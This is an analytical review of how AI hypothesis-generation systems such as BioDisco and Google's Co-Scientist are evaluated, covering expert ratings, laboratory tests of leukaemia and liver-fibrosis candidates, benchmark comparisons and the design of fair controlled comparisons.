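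A correct hypothesis can also count as a miss because nobody has tested it yet. BioDisco proposed that GPR153 acts on blood vessels through the protein CEBPB. If no laboratory studies this in the next few years, a temporal test will score it the same as a false hypothesis.

The opposite error is to reward obvious ideas. If a drug works against one type of breast cancer, researchers will probably try it against another, and a system can score well by predicting such steps. Scientists need the least help with these hypotheses. A system that proposed only ideas nobody else would have had might get a very low score, at least until someone followed them up.

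### What experts thought of BioDisco's hypotheses

Experts can judge an idea without waiting for a published result. Nine experts, five in cardiovascular medicine and four in immunology, rated BioDisco's hypotheses before and after refinement. Each group rated five pairs of hypotheses. The experts gave scores from 1 to 5 on BioDisco's usual four criteria and stated how confident they were.

Some people give lower scores than others, so Ke and colleagues analysed the ratings with a Rasch model, a method that comes from educational testing. It separates the severity of the rater from the quality of the hypothesis. The probability that rater *i* gives hypothesis *j* a score of *k* or less on criterion *m* is

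*P*(score ≤ *k*) = Φ(τ(*k*) − η), with η = β(*m*) + *u*(*i*) + *v*(*j*, *m*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number into a probability, and τ(*k*) is the threshold between a score of *k* and the next score up. The term β(*m*) reflects how high scores on the criterion tend to be, *u*(*i*) is the rater's leniency, and *v*(*j*, *m*) is the quality of the hypothesis on that criterion.

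Suppose the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5, and β and *v* add up to 0.5. A rater of average leniency (*u* = 0) has a 50% chance of giving a 4 or a 5, while a severe rater (*u* = −1) has a 16% chance. If a rater who gives one hypothesis a low score also gives low scores to the others, the model attributes the low score to the rater rather than to the hypothesis.

The immunologists gave consistently high scores. Their five pairs all came from one prompt, about exhausted T cells in lung cancer, which Ke and colleagues ran five times. The cardiovascular experts rated hypotheses on five topics and disagreed more about novelty. Some experts commented that a few hypotheses had little novelty or proposed intricate connections that nobody had validated.

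The gain in novelty after refinement is measured only against BioDisco's own hypotheses before refinement. The experts saw no hypotheses from a single model or from another scientist, so the high scores may partly reflect these experts' generosity towards any plausible idea in their field. The Rasch model corrects for differences between raters, but it can't correct for leniency they all share.

### Co-Scientist's narrow lead with experts

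Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to compare Co-Scientist with competing models. The experts had set 15 research goals, and for 11 of them they ranked the answers of Co-Scientist, OpenAI's o1 and two Gemini 2.0 models from 1 (most preferred) to 4. The answers appeared in random order, and the experts didn't know which system had written each one.

Co-Scientist had the best average rank (2.36) and the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5). Gottweis and colleagues report that experts preferred it but warn that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

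The warning is justified, because Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is very close to 2.5, the average expected if experts ranked the four systems at random. With one ranking per goal, its 11 ranks add up to 26, compared with 27.5 expected by chance. If two of those rankings had placed it one position lower, its average would have been 2.55, slightly worse than chance. Random rankings across 11 goals would typically give averages within about 0.34 of 2.5, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.14.

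The average rank also means that Co-Scientist was far from a consistent first choice. A system that came first on half the goals and second on the rest would average 1.5. Its impact rating was also modest, at 3.09, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Co-Scientist may have a real advantage that the test was too small to detect, but this result alone is little evidence that hours of debate and revision produce ideas experts prefer.

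### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts may change their minds about an idea once someone has tried it. The best evidence on this comes from computer science, where carrying out an idea can take weeks instead of years.

In 2024, Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 language technology researchers to write research ideas or to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers' (an average of 5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10) but slightly less feasible. Many people took this as evidence that language models could already compete with experts at coming up with research ideas.

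In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from the AI and some from humans. Each participant spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the criteria.

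One likely explanation is that a proposal can leave out difficulties, while a finished project shows whether the method worked and how it compares with simpler ones. AI-generated ideas may therefore look better as proposals than they really are. If this is also true in biology, high ratings for an untested hypothesis from BioDisco or Co-Scientist don't reliably predict what an experiment will find.

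This comparison calls for caution because the study covered only one field and a small number of projects, and its AI ideas came from a 2024 model that is much weaker than current ones. How well an idea is carried out also depends on the person doing it. But the main result is a change in the scores of the same ideas, which is harder to dismiss than a difference between two separate groups. It suggests that a developer who can try only a few ideas should still do so, even if expert ratings of hundreds are available.

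### Leukaemia drugs chosen with expert help

The most direct test of a biomedical hypothesis is a laboratory experiment. Co-Scientist's largest set of experiments looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a fast-growing cancer of the blood.

Gottweis and colleagues showed oncologists Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drug candidates. The oncologists chose five, favouring drugs that act on several processes behind relapse and treatment resistance. The laboratory then added each drug to cultures of leukaemia cells and measured how many cells survived.

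Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the cells' viability, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. Binimetinib was particularly potent, halving growth in three of the four leukaemia cell lines at a concentration as low as 2 nanomolar (nM). Halving the growth of the non-leukaemic control cells took a much higher concentration.

These results show that the pipeline can find active drugs, but they are weaker evidence that it can discover new uses for them, because all three successful drugs already had evidence to support their use against leukaemia, and doctors had tried binimetinib in patients. Cerivastatin is a cholesterol drug that its manufacturer withdrew in 2001 after deaths from muscle breakdown. This weakens the usual argument for reusing approved drugs, that they are known to be safe. Pravastatin, which failed, blocks the same enzyme as cerivastatin,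 so a hypothesis that named only this enzyme would not have distinguished between the two drugs.

A later exercise shows why an active drug is still far from a treatment. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist clinical information and asked which patients might benefit from binimetinib. It chose frail patients who had already had many treatments, because the body breaks binimetinib down in a way that avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal drugs. The reasoning about interactions is useful, but heavily treated patients were also the group in which the earlier trial had disappointing results. Unless the new proposal excludes patients with the mutation studied in that trial, it repeats a problem that Co-Scientist's original proposal avoided.

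### New leukaemia candidates

In a second round, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML. It received no feedback from experts and no data on which genes cancer cells need to survive. Experts reviewed its ranked list and selected nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide, of which only KIRA6 had a clear effect.

The table shows the IC50 of KIRA6, the concentration that halves growth, for each cell type. A lower IC50 means the cells are more sensitive to the drug.

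| Cells | IC50 (nM) | Dose relative to control cells |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 0.06 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 0.8 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 4.8 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 9.7 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | 1 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. They suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test in another experiment, but the other results are poor. NOMO-1 was only slightly more sensitive than the control, and a dose that halved the growth of HL-60 or MOLM-13 would harm the control cells more than the leukaemia cells.

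The experiment also doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism. Co-Scientist chose KIRA6 because it blocks the protein IRE1α, but KIRA6 can block other proteins too. To test the mechanism, a laboratory could remove IRE1α from KG-1a cells and check whether KIRA6 still kills them. If it does, KIRA6 works by a different mechanism from the one Co-Scientist proposed.

The two failures are uncertain as well. Gottweis and colleagues report that nanvuranlat and leflunomide had limited effect on MOLM-13 cells, which were also the least sensitive to KIRA6. KIRA6 might have counted as a failure too if the laboratory had judged it by MOLM-13 alone, and nanvuranlat and leflunomide might still work against a different cell line.

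### Drug combinations

Co-Scientist also proposed seven combinations of two or three drugs. The aim was synergy, meaning that drugs achieve more together than their separate effects would predict. For pairs, the researchers used the combination index:

CI = *d*₁/*D*₁ + *d*₂/*D*₂

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the doses of the two drugs that together produce a certain effect, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the doses of each that would produce it alone. Suppose it takes 100 nM of either drug alone to halve growth, but 30 nM of one and 40 nM of the other are enough together. The index is then 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A value below 1 indicates synergy, and a value above 1 means the drugs work against each other.

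Most of the combinations showed synergy in MOLM-13 cells. In KG-1a cells, which have a mutation associated with resistance to chemotherapy, the combinations showed both synergy and antagonism, sometimes for the same combination at different doses. The mixed results in KG-1a make the findings less encouraging, because doctors most need new combinations for resistant cancers.

For combinations of three drugs, the additional charts also tend to overstate synergy. To show three doses in two dimensions, they display the strongest positive interaction across all doses of the third drug. Picking the strongest of several noisy measurements makes synergy look greater than it would at a dose chosen in advance.

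Gottweis and colleagues say that all the leukaemia experiments are an early check and can't replace animal studies or clinical trials. A drug that kills cells in a dish may never reach a high enough concentration in a patient, or may harm healthy tissue that the dish doesn't contain.

### Liver fibrosis targets

The second laboratory test concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Co-Scientist had to propose epigenetic targets (proteins that switch genes on or off without changing the DNA) and drugs that act on them. Experts selected three top-ranked targets. The laboratory tried the drugs on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown from cells.

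Drugs for two of the three targets reduced signs of fibrosis in liver organoids without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. Organoids contain several types of liver cell, so they model the disease more closely than a culture of one cell type, but they lack a blood supply and a complete immune system.

Gottweis and colleagues call the targets novel and present the link between cancer and liver fibrosis as unexpected. When the first results came out in 2025, Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that the proposal was not new because the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

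The two sides may be using different standards. A drug with a known effect on scarring in general may still be untested in human liver organoids. Confirming the effect there is useful to someone who wants to start a clinical trial, but it is weaker evidence that Co-Scientist can find connections that specialists have missed. The same applies to KIRA6, because other researchers had already studied its target in leukaemia.

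### The phage-tail hypothesis and the 2023 paper

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns how genes for antibiotic resistance spread. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some bacteria carry pieces of mobile DNA called cf-PICIs, which make their own capsids but not tails. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs could appear in very different species, when a phage tail usually attaches to only a few.

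Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs get into different bacteria. They had already found the answer in experiments but had not yet published it. The cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages, and each type of tail gives them access to different bacteria. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched this result. The researchers assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses and report that some of them opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

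An important strength of the test is that the answer was unpublished, so the model could not have learned it from a paper. According to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google confirmed that it did not.

The headline comparison between two days and many years is misleading, however, because the scientists spent much of their time on experiments to prove the mechanism, and Co-Scientist did none of these. It would be fairer to compare Co-Scientist's two days with the time the scientists took to think of the hypothesis.

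The more serious criticism is that Co-Scientist already had most of the answer. In 2023, the same group had published a paper on how these elements steal phage tails to spread, and the researchers gave this paper to the system. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* also lists private documents among the sources that the system used. From the 2023 paper and the question, the remaining step was fairly short:

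1. The elements use tails that they take from phages.
2. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter.
3. The same elements occur in many species.
4. They therefore probably use tails from many kinds of phage.

Penadés accepts much of this. He has said that "Everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the achievement was to put the pieces together. He has also said that the other four hypotheses made sense, and that his team started working on one it had never considered.

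Co-Scientist found the step easier than the researchers did, possibly because it ignored a restriction they believed in. In 2023, they thought that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside it. Ignoring the restriction helped here because it was wrong, but ignoring a correct one would produce hypotheses that contradict good evidence.

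Gottweis and colleagues write that Co-Scientist reached the hypothesis "independently" and with "only minimal background information". "Independently" is fair if it means that nobody told the system the answer. "Only minimal background information" is harder to accept, because the 2023 paper was highly relevant. This is a mild form of leakage through the prompt, in which the system receives a selection of the right clues without the answer itself. Someone who doesn't yet know the answer couldn't use it to choose the papers.

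Even so, combining published facts is a real contribution. Literature-based discovery has had this aim since Swanson's work in the 1980s, and specialists in this field had not made the connection quickly. The result supports the claim that Co-Scientist can draw a useful inference from material that a good scientist has prepared, but it is weak evidence that the system can produce a breakthrough from a short question alone.

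Penadés and colleagues also benchmarked Co-Scientist against other language models on a single question. A test like this can show that a system is able to find a good answer, but not how often it does.

### Robin and the eye-disease candidate

In Co-Scientist's drug experiments, the laboratory work came at the end. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, counts a research loop as externally validated only when something outside the system, such as a physical measurement, determines whether a result changes the next hypothesis. A laboratory test of the final candidate doesn't qualify, because it can't correct the search that produced the candidate.

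Robin comes closer to this standard. It looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. Human researchers tested an initial set of drugs in cell cultures. Robin analysed the results, which pointed to a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. It then used them to propose further candidates, including ripasudil, which also blocks ROCK and which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Ripasudil helped the cultured cells clear more debris.

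The follow-up experiment that Robin proposed showed higher activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. ABCA1 may be a new target for treatment. The follow-up is more informative than a single success because Robin had to interpret measurements that did not exist when the run began.

Robin's developers claim that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. This novelty is narrow, like that of KIRA6 in leukaemia, because other researchers had already studied ROCK inhibitors in the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Like Co-Scientist's evidence, Robin's comes from cultured cells, so it doesn't show that the drug preserves sight in patients.

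### Co-Scientist's 2026 follow-up

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) introduced an extended version of Co-Scientist that also helps with experiments and writes papers. The tests covered materials science, biology and computer science. According to TechFeed, people led the materials work, shared the biology work with the system and left the computer science to it.

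In the materials test, researchers used Co-Scientist to look for a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials that laboratories usually produce with hazardous chemicals. Co-Scientist wrote recipes for a semi-automated furnace and revised them over 25 rounds of human feedback. The result was a layered material with important similarities to the target, but the researchers have not yet confirmed its atomic structure, so it is too early to say that the recipe works.

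In another experiment, the system adapted recipes for three semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment. All three grew as single layers at the first attempt, and preparing a recipe took minutes instead of days. But the crystals were smaller and less even than those from optimised recipes, and a person still had to load the samples. Schmidgall said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

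The biology test is the strongest test of prediction. Researchers had engineered *E. coli* to spread in different patterns depending on the dose of a chemical. From a few images, Co-Scientist predicted the patterns across a range of doses, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. Using unpublished measurements avoids leakage from the literature, and because the answer is numerical, nobody has to judge how similar two sentences are. But predicting measurements between known conditions is a more limited task than proposing a new mechanism.

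In computer science, the system designed a method for using extra computation that did better than six leading models on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer also found less potential for harm in the method's answers. Schmidgall and colleagues then had 30 experts write 450 reviews of papers that the system had produced from start to finish. The experts found that modules designed to make the system more reliable reduced invented claims and plagiarism. The reviews are useful evidence about the modules, but not about whether the papers' ideas were better than other ideas.

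Together, these tests bring experimental results into the system's work much more than the 2025 experiments did, but they are a small number of selected examples. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review from the same month, describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

### Missing failures and missing controls

It is unclear how often the hypotheses fail, which makes the laboratory results harder to interpret. The table shows how many hypotheses reached the laboratory in Co-Scientist's tests of single drugs and of liver targets.

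| Test | How experts chose | Tested | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, first round | From the 30 top-ranked drugs | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, new candidates | From a ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis | From the top-ranked targets | 3 | 2 |

Gottweis and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the drugs that didn't work. But only four of the eight leukaemia drugs worked, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 16% to 84%. The difference between the two rounds could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from it whether new candidates are less likely to work than those with earlier evidence.

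The figures also describe only the hypotheses that experts selected. In the first round, 25 of the 30 drugs were never tested in the laboratory. If the oncologists were good at recognising promising drugs, the success rate for the whole list would be lower than three in five. Gottweis and colleagues report that experts spent less than an hour setting up the leukaemia task and about three hours reviewing the results, but even this little time may have contributed a lot to the outcome.

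Gottweis and colleagues compared leukaemia cells with other cells, which helps to show whether a drug is selective. They report no control arm for the ideas themselves in the drug experiments, which would show how much the AI system contributed. They could have tested drugs that the oncologists had proposed without help, or drugs from a single prompt to Gemini, in the same cells and at the same doses.

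Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, so Co-Scientist's three successes out of five are hard to judge without a comparison. The published results don't show how often drugs chosen by the oncologists themselves, or by a single Gemini prompt, would have worked. If half of the oncologists' own choices also worked, Co-Scientist would mainly save them time. If only one in 20 did, three out of five would be impressive. And if a single Gemini prompt did as well as Co-Scientist, the tournament and the many agents would have added little.

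Novelty needs a similar check, since a drug can work even if the idea behind it isn't new. *Autonomous Research Agents* found a reported method for verifying novelty in only 38% of the systems it surveyed. The disputes over liver fibrosis and phage tails suggest that the check should also record what the user supplied, because a literature search alone won't show how much of the answer was in the prompt.

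Some researchers have started to include a plain model as a control. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, by Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, compares an agent that updates its hypotheses after each round of results with a plain model that relies only on what it learned in training. They ran 800 independently replicated experiments on the task of finding changes that alter the appearance of cells. In this design, the agent's successes count in its favour only if it succeeds more often than the plain model.

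## What a fair comparison of these systems would require

A laboratory choosing between BioDisco and Co-Scientist needs to know how the two perform on the same questions. Ke and colleagues write that a direct comparison of competing systems would be valuable but difficult, because the systems differ in their language models, data, knowledge graphs and judging models as well as in design. If BioDisco on GPT-4.1 lost to Co-Scientist on a new Gemini model, the cause could be Co-Scientist's tournament or the stronger model.

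### Existing head-to-head comparisons

No published study seems to have run all five systems on the same research goals. In the abstract of their 2026 BioDisco paper, Ke and colleagues don't name the "generalist biomedical agents" that BioDisco outperformed. If Biomni was one of them, readers could credit the win to BioDisco's feedback loop only if both systems had the same model and budget.

*DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran its own graph-searching agent, Biomni and ToolUniverse on the same model, GPT-5. When asked to identify a promising drug target, DeepEvidence was right 68% of the time, Biomni 56% and ToolUniverse 40%. The paper attributes the lead to DeepEvidence's deeper searches, since the other two typically make only a few before they answer. But deeper searching usually costs more, so a larger budget could explain part of the lead. The test also looks small,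 because most scores on the paper's new tasks are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 questions per task. If so, DeepEvidence beat Biomni by three answers. The questions also have known answers, unlike a new hypothesis.

Specialised systems have done less well against general-purpose agents. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) introduced MechHypoBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks, in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*. For each task, they took a mechanism from a published paper, turned it into a numerical model and used the model to generate outcomes for the conditions in an unrelated real dataset. An agent analyses part of the data and writes a hypothesis about what produced it. A separate language model reads only the hypothesis and predicts whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same in comparisons the agent never saw. The table shows how often these predictions were correct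 for three systems, all using GPT-5.6 Sol.

| System | Tasks | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent | All 300 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| AI-Scientist-v2, idea stage only | All 300 | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| Codex | Subset of 40 | 47.1 | 35.8 |
| AutoDiscovery | Subset of 40 | 27.5 | 27.1 |

AutoDiscovery, which searches for surprising results, did much worse than Codex even though it made an average of 112 model calls per task. The comparison is weaker evidence about AI-Scientist-v2, the second version of The AI Scientist, because Xie and colleagues tested only the part that generates ideas.

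The nearest thing to a test of Co-Scientist's design against a plain model comes from materials science. In *Matter to Mechanism*, Sourav, He and colleagues (2026) collected 2,645 problems from papers, many of them about batteries, and asked several systems to propose solutions. Open Co-Scientist, an open-source program modelled on Google's workflow, scored 0.379 out of 1. Gemini scored 0.388 with a detailed prompt and 0.379 with a weaker one. Retrieving papers changed Gemini's score by only 0.0001. The best AI score, 0.427, came from ChemDFM-8B, a small model specialised in chemistry.

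These scores come from automatic formulas, and at least one of them is doubtful. On the formula for how well a hypothesis addresses the stated problem, the hypotheses from the original papers scored 0.110, lower than those of every AI system. An imitation of Google's system may also lack whatever makes the original work well. The result is a reason to doubt that the workflow alone improves hypotheses, but weak evidence about Google's own system.

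Researchers often have to alter a rival system before they can test it. *Debate as Reward* (2026) changed ResearchAgent's prompt to get shorter answers and used only the method section of its output as the idea, which left out the problem and the experiment. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave AI-Scientist-v2 the same computing resources and datasets as its own agent. AI-Scientist-v2 did not use the datasets because it is designed to gather its own, so equal access did not make the test equal.

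### Holding the other conditions equal

Every system should use the same language model, because the model can matter more than the design. In Xie and colleagues' test, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex raised the score on easy tasks by 23 points, while keeping DeepSeek and replacing Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code raised it by 8. With GLM-5.2, switching from Codex to Claude Code added 5 points on easy tasks and none on hard ones. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with a second model, in case one system's prompts suit the first.

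The systems also need equal budgets, because Gottweis and colleagues found that Co-Scientist's automated ratings keep rising with more computation. A fair budget would cover all spending during a run, including tokens, searches and calls to tools such as AlphaFold. A single spending limit could still favour one design. A tournament would barely start on BioDisco's usual 7 cents, while $70 would pay for far more than the three rounds of revision that BioDisco allows. Testing each system at 10 cents, $1 and $10 per hypothesis would show whether the ranking depends on the budget.

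The systems should also draw on the same literature up to the same date. *AstaBench* (2025), which introduces a set of tests for research agents, notes that without shared search tools, a winning agent may simply have had a better source of information. The knowledge graph should come from the same papers as the search results. Otherwise, a test of PrimeKG against PubMed would compare knowledge from 2022 with current knowledge, and researchers could not tell whether the format or the age of the information made the difference. The cut-off date should be later than the end of the model's training data, so that the model hasn't been trained on findings that the search tools exclude.

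Scientists with no connection to the developers should set the research goals before they see any output. Each goal would need several forms, because Intelliscope takes two entities and ResearchAgent takes a paper. A goal about GPR153 could include a short description, the pair "GPR153" and "vascular injury", and one relevant paper. Every system should receive all three, because a paper can contain much of the answer, as in Co-Scientist's phage-tail test. The systems also have to attempt the same goals. In MechHypoBench, comparing AutoDiscovery's 27.5% on the easy tasks it attempted with Codex's score on all the easy tasks would almost double the gap found on the tasks they shared.

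Even with the systems' names hidden, experts would soon recognise them by the length of their outputs, because BioDisco writes one long sentence and SciAgents can write 8,100 words. To hide this difference, an editor could reduce each output to a hypothesis, a mechanism and a proposed test in 150 words. This would remove useful detail from the longer proposals, so after recording their verdicts, the experts could read the originals and note whether they would change their minds. The experts should answer a concrete question, such as which of two hypotheses they would test first in their own laboratory.

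The comparison should also include a plain model with the same budget, to show whether a system's design adds anything beyond extra attempts. The graph should be tested against a copy with shuffled links, which gives the model as much text but no meaningful connections. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) used a randomized control when they tested an AI system on data about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The system's hypotheses held up in a separate group of patients, and the system distinguished the real signal from the randomized control.

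### Sixteen versions of one program

Comparing whole systems helps a user choose between them, but it doesn't show which features cause the differences in their results. To find that out, a developer has to switch features on and off within one program. BioDisco would be a good choice because it already has a graph, a search, a reviewer and scoring, and its users can change the language model. Switching each of these four features on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 versions.

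Each version has to work as a program. With a reviewer but no scoring, the program could revise the hypothesis a fixed number of times and return the last version. With scoring but no reviewer, it could generate many hypotheses and return the one with the highest score. If the graph and search are also off, this second version is the plain model with equal compute.

Developers more often add features one after another, and then the order affects which feature gets the credit. Suppose experts compare the output of four versions with a fixed set of reference hypotheses and prefer the program's output at these rates:

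| | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 50% | 51% |
| With search | 52% | 60% |

A developer who adds search first will credit search with 2 points and the reviewer with 8. One who adds the reviewer first will credit the reviewer with 1 point and search with 9. Testing all four versions (neither feature, each alone, and both) shows that search adds 5.5 points and the reviewer 4.5, averaged over the two orders. Together they add 10 points, 7 more than the sum of what each adds alone. This could happen if a reviewer without access to papers has little to base its criticism on.

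*BioDyad* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in an agent that builds machine learning models for biomedicine. Extra biomedical resources helped only when the agent also had a memory or tested its work in stages. A developer who added the resources first and saw no benefit might have dropped them.

Ke and colleagues' ablation already covers every combination of two bundles, one containing the graph and search and the other containing the reviewer and scoring. The 16 versions would vary each of these four parts separately.

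A smaller design starts with the full system and removes one feature at a time, which takes five versions. It shows what the full system loses without each feature, but it can miss the value of features that substitute for each other. If the graph and search supply the same facts, removing either one makes little difference, so both look unnecessary even though the system needs one of them.

Another option is to run only the eight versions that have one or three features on. This half includes scoring alone and the three-feature combinations that match the corrected ticks for Co-Scientist, SciAgents and ResearchAgent. It gives the average effect of each feature, provided that no three features have a special effect together. But it can't separate the extra benefit of combining the graph with search from that of combining the reviewer with scoring. The calculation gives only the difference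 between the two, so if they were equally large they would cancel out and the developer would see neither.

### How many research goals the test needs

If experts compare hypotheses in pairs, the simplest result is a win rate. Suppose one system really wins 60% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent goals they need is approximately

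*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194.

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The required number falls quickly as the advantage grows:

| True win rate | Goals needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Co-Scientist's expert comparison covered 11 goals, too few to reliably detect even a large difference between systems. Suppose the results are judged with a sign test, which counts wins and losses. If two systems are equally good, one of them will win at least 9 of the 11 goals about 6.5% of the time, so 9 wins don't reach the 5% significance level. The chance of at least 10 wins is 1.2%, so a system would have to win at least 10 goals to pass. A system with a true win rate of 60% would pass only 3% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 80% would pass about a third of the time.

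Asking more experts about each goal helps less than adding goals, because experts who judge the same goal base their verdicts partly on the same two hypotheses. If verdicts on the same goal have a correlation of 0.5, three experts count as 1.5 independent ones. With three experts per goal, the study would need about 130 goals instead of 194, but 390 verdicts instead of 194.

In the 16-version design, an expert could compare four pairs of versions for each goal instead of all 120 possible pairs. There would be one pair for each feature, and the two versions in a pair would differ only in that feature. The settings of the other three features would rotate from goal to goal, so that each feature is tested with all eight combinations of the others. Testing four features also increases the chance of a false positive. Requiring each result to be significant at the 1.25% level corrects for this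 and raises the number of goals needed from 194 to about 276.

A study of this size is affordable. It would need about 2,200 hypotheses, which would cost roughly $160 at BioDisco's price. It would also need 1,104 comparisons, which at ten minutes each would take 184 hours, or four hours for each of 46 experts. Finding enough specialists for 276 different goals would probably be harder than paying for the computation.

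Testing how features work together takes many more goals. Suppose search wins 65% of its comparisons when the program has a reviewer and 55% when it doesn't. Detecting that difference with the same power would take about 750 goals, even at the 5% level. A first study could measure each feature's average effect and test for only the largest combined effects, leaving the smaller ones to later work.

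### What current benchmarks can contribute

Comparing agents on benchmarks is cheaper because a program can score the answers. AstaBench has the strongest controls. It contains more than 2,400 problems covering literature search, coding, data analysis and other parts of research, many taken from real users' requests. All agents can use the same search tools on the same collection of papers, and the leaderboard accounts for each agent's tools and running costs. But hypotheses are only a small part of what it tests, so a high overall score could come from good coding.

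HypoBench, from 2025, is closer to the subject because it asks models to explain patterns in 194 datasets. But according to Xie and colleagues' overview of benchmarks, it has no set-up for agents that run their own analyses, so it can't measure how much tools help. Among its 2026 successors, EurekaBench has 26 tasks in simulated environments where agents can run repeated experiments, and MechBench has 512 tasks that ask for a structured model of a mechanism.

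The table compares four other benchmarks from 2026. LatchBio's *Quantifying frontier model performance* and a post by the company Phylo describe the last two.

| Benchmark | Task | Best AI result | Control of tools and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechHypoBench | Explain what produced a dataset | 64.9% on easy tasks, 50.8% on hard | Same data; 30-minute limit for general agents |
| Matter to Mechanism | Propose a solution to a materials problem | 0.427 out of 1 | Same problem description |
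| LatchBio's benchmark | Use experimental evidence to make decisions about antibodies | 53% | 20 combinations of model and surrounding program |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | Answer drug-discovery questions with code and databases | 51.6% | Shared environment adapted from Biomni |

In LatchBio's results, Anthropic's Opus 5 came first running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished well behind running in a different program, PI. Because both the model and the program differed, these two results alone can't separate the effect of one from that of the other.

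MechHypoBench has the most useful scoring method for hypotheses, because it tests what a hypothesis predicts and ignores how well it reads. Its percentages still need careful interpretation, because a hypothesis from the wrong task can score well. When Xie and colleagues gave the scoring model hypotheses from other tasks, 40% of the predictions on hard tasks were correct, which was higher than the score for several of the agents. This is partly because every agent failed to produce a valid answer for some tasks, and a missing answer scores only about 17%. On a second measure, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the mismatched hypotheses did much worse than the agents.

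None of these benchmarks shows whether a scientist should spend money testing a new idea. They could still save the experts time, for instance by showing which of the 16 versions often fail to produce a usable answer.

### Closed systems, ageing tasks and the need for experiments

Outsiders can't modify Co-Scientist, so they can't measure the effect of removing its tournament. They could still compare the whole system with open systems and a plain model, and record its costs. From the results, a laboratory could tell whether Co-Scientist is worth using, but not why. Google could help explain why by running versions with features switched off and giving the outputs to independent experts. Google would still control the runs, so outsiders should set the goals and Google should publish every output, including the failures.

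Fixed tasks also become outdated quickly. A newer model's training data may already contain the answers to TruthHypo's questions. MechHypoBench reduces this problem by generating its own outcomes and replacing the original names of the variables. For open-ended hypotheses, organisers could keep the procedure but ask scientists for new goals every year. Results about features will also become outdated, since a better model may benefit less from a reviewer. Including an older model in each new round would show whether a feature's effect is shrinking.

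A more basic objection, and a correct one, is that expert opinion can't settle whether a hypothesis is true. The fall in ratings after researchers carried out AI-generated ideas in computer science strengthens it. But experiments alone would be a slow way to compare designs. If half of one system's hypotheses succeed in the laboratory and a quarter of another's do, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 58 hypotheses from each, or 116 experiments. Testing 16 versions on the same scale would take 928 experiments, whereas Co-Scientist's leukaemia study tested eight single drugs.

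According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A system that only generates more ideas is of little use to a scientist who already has more than the laboratory can test.

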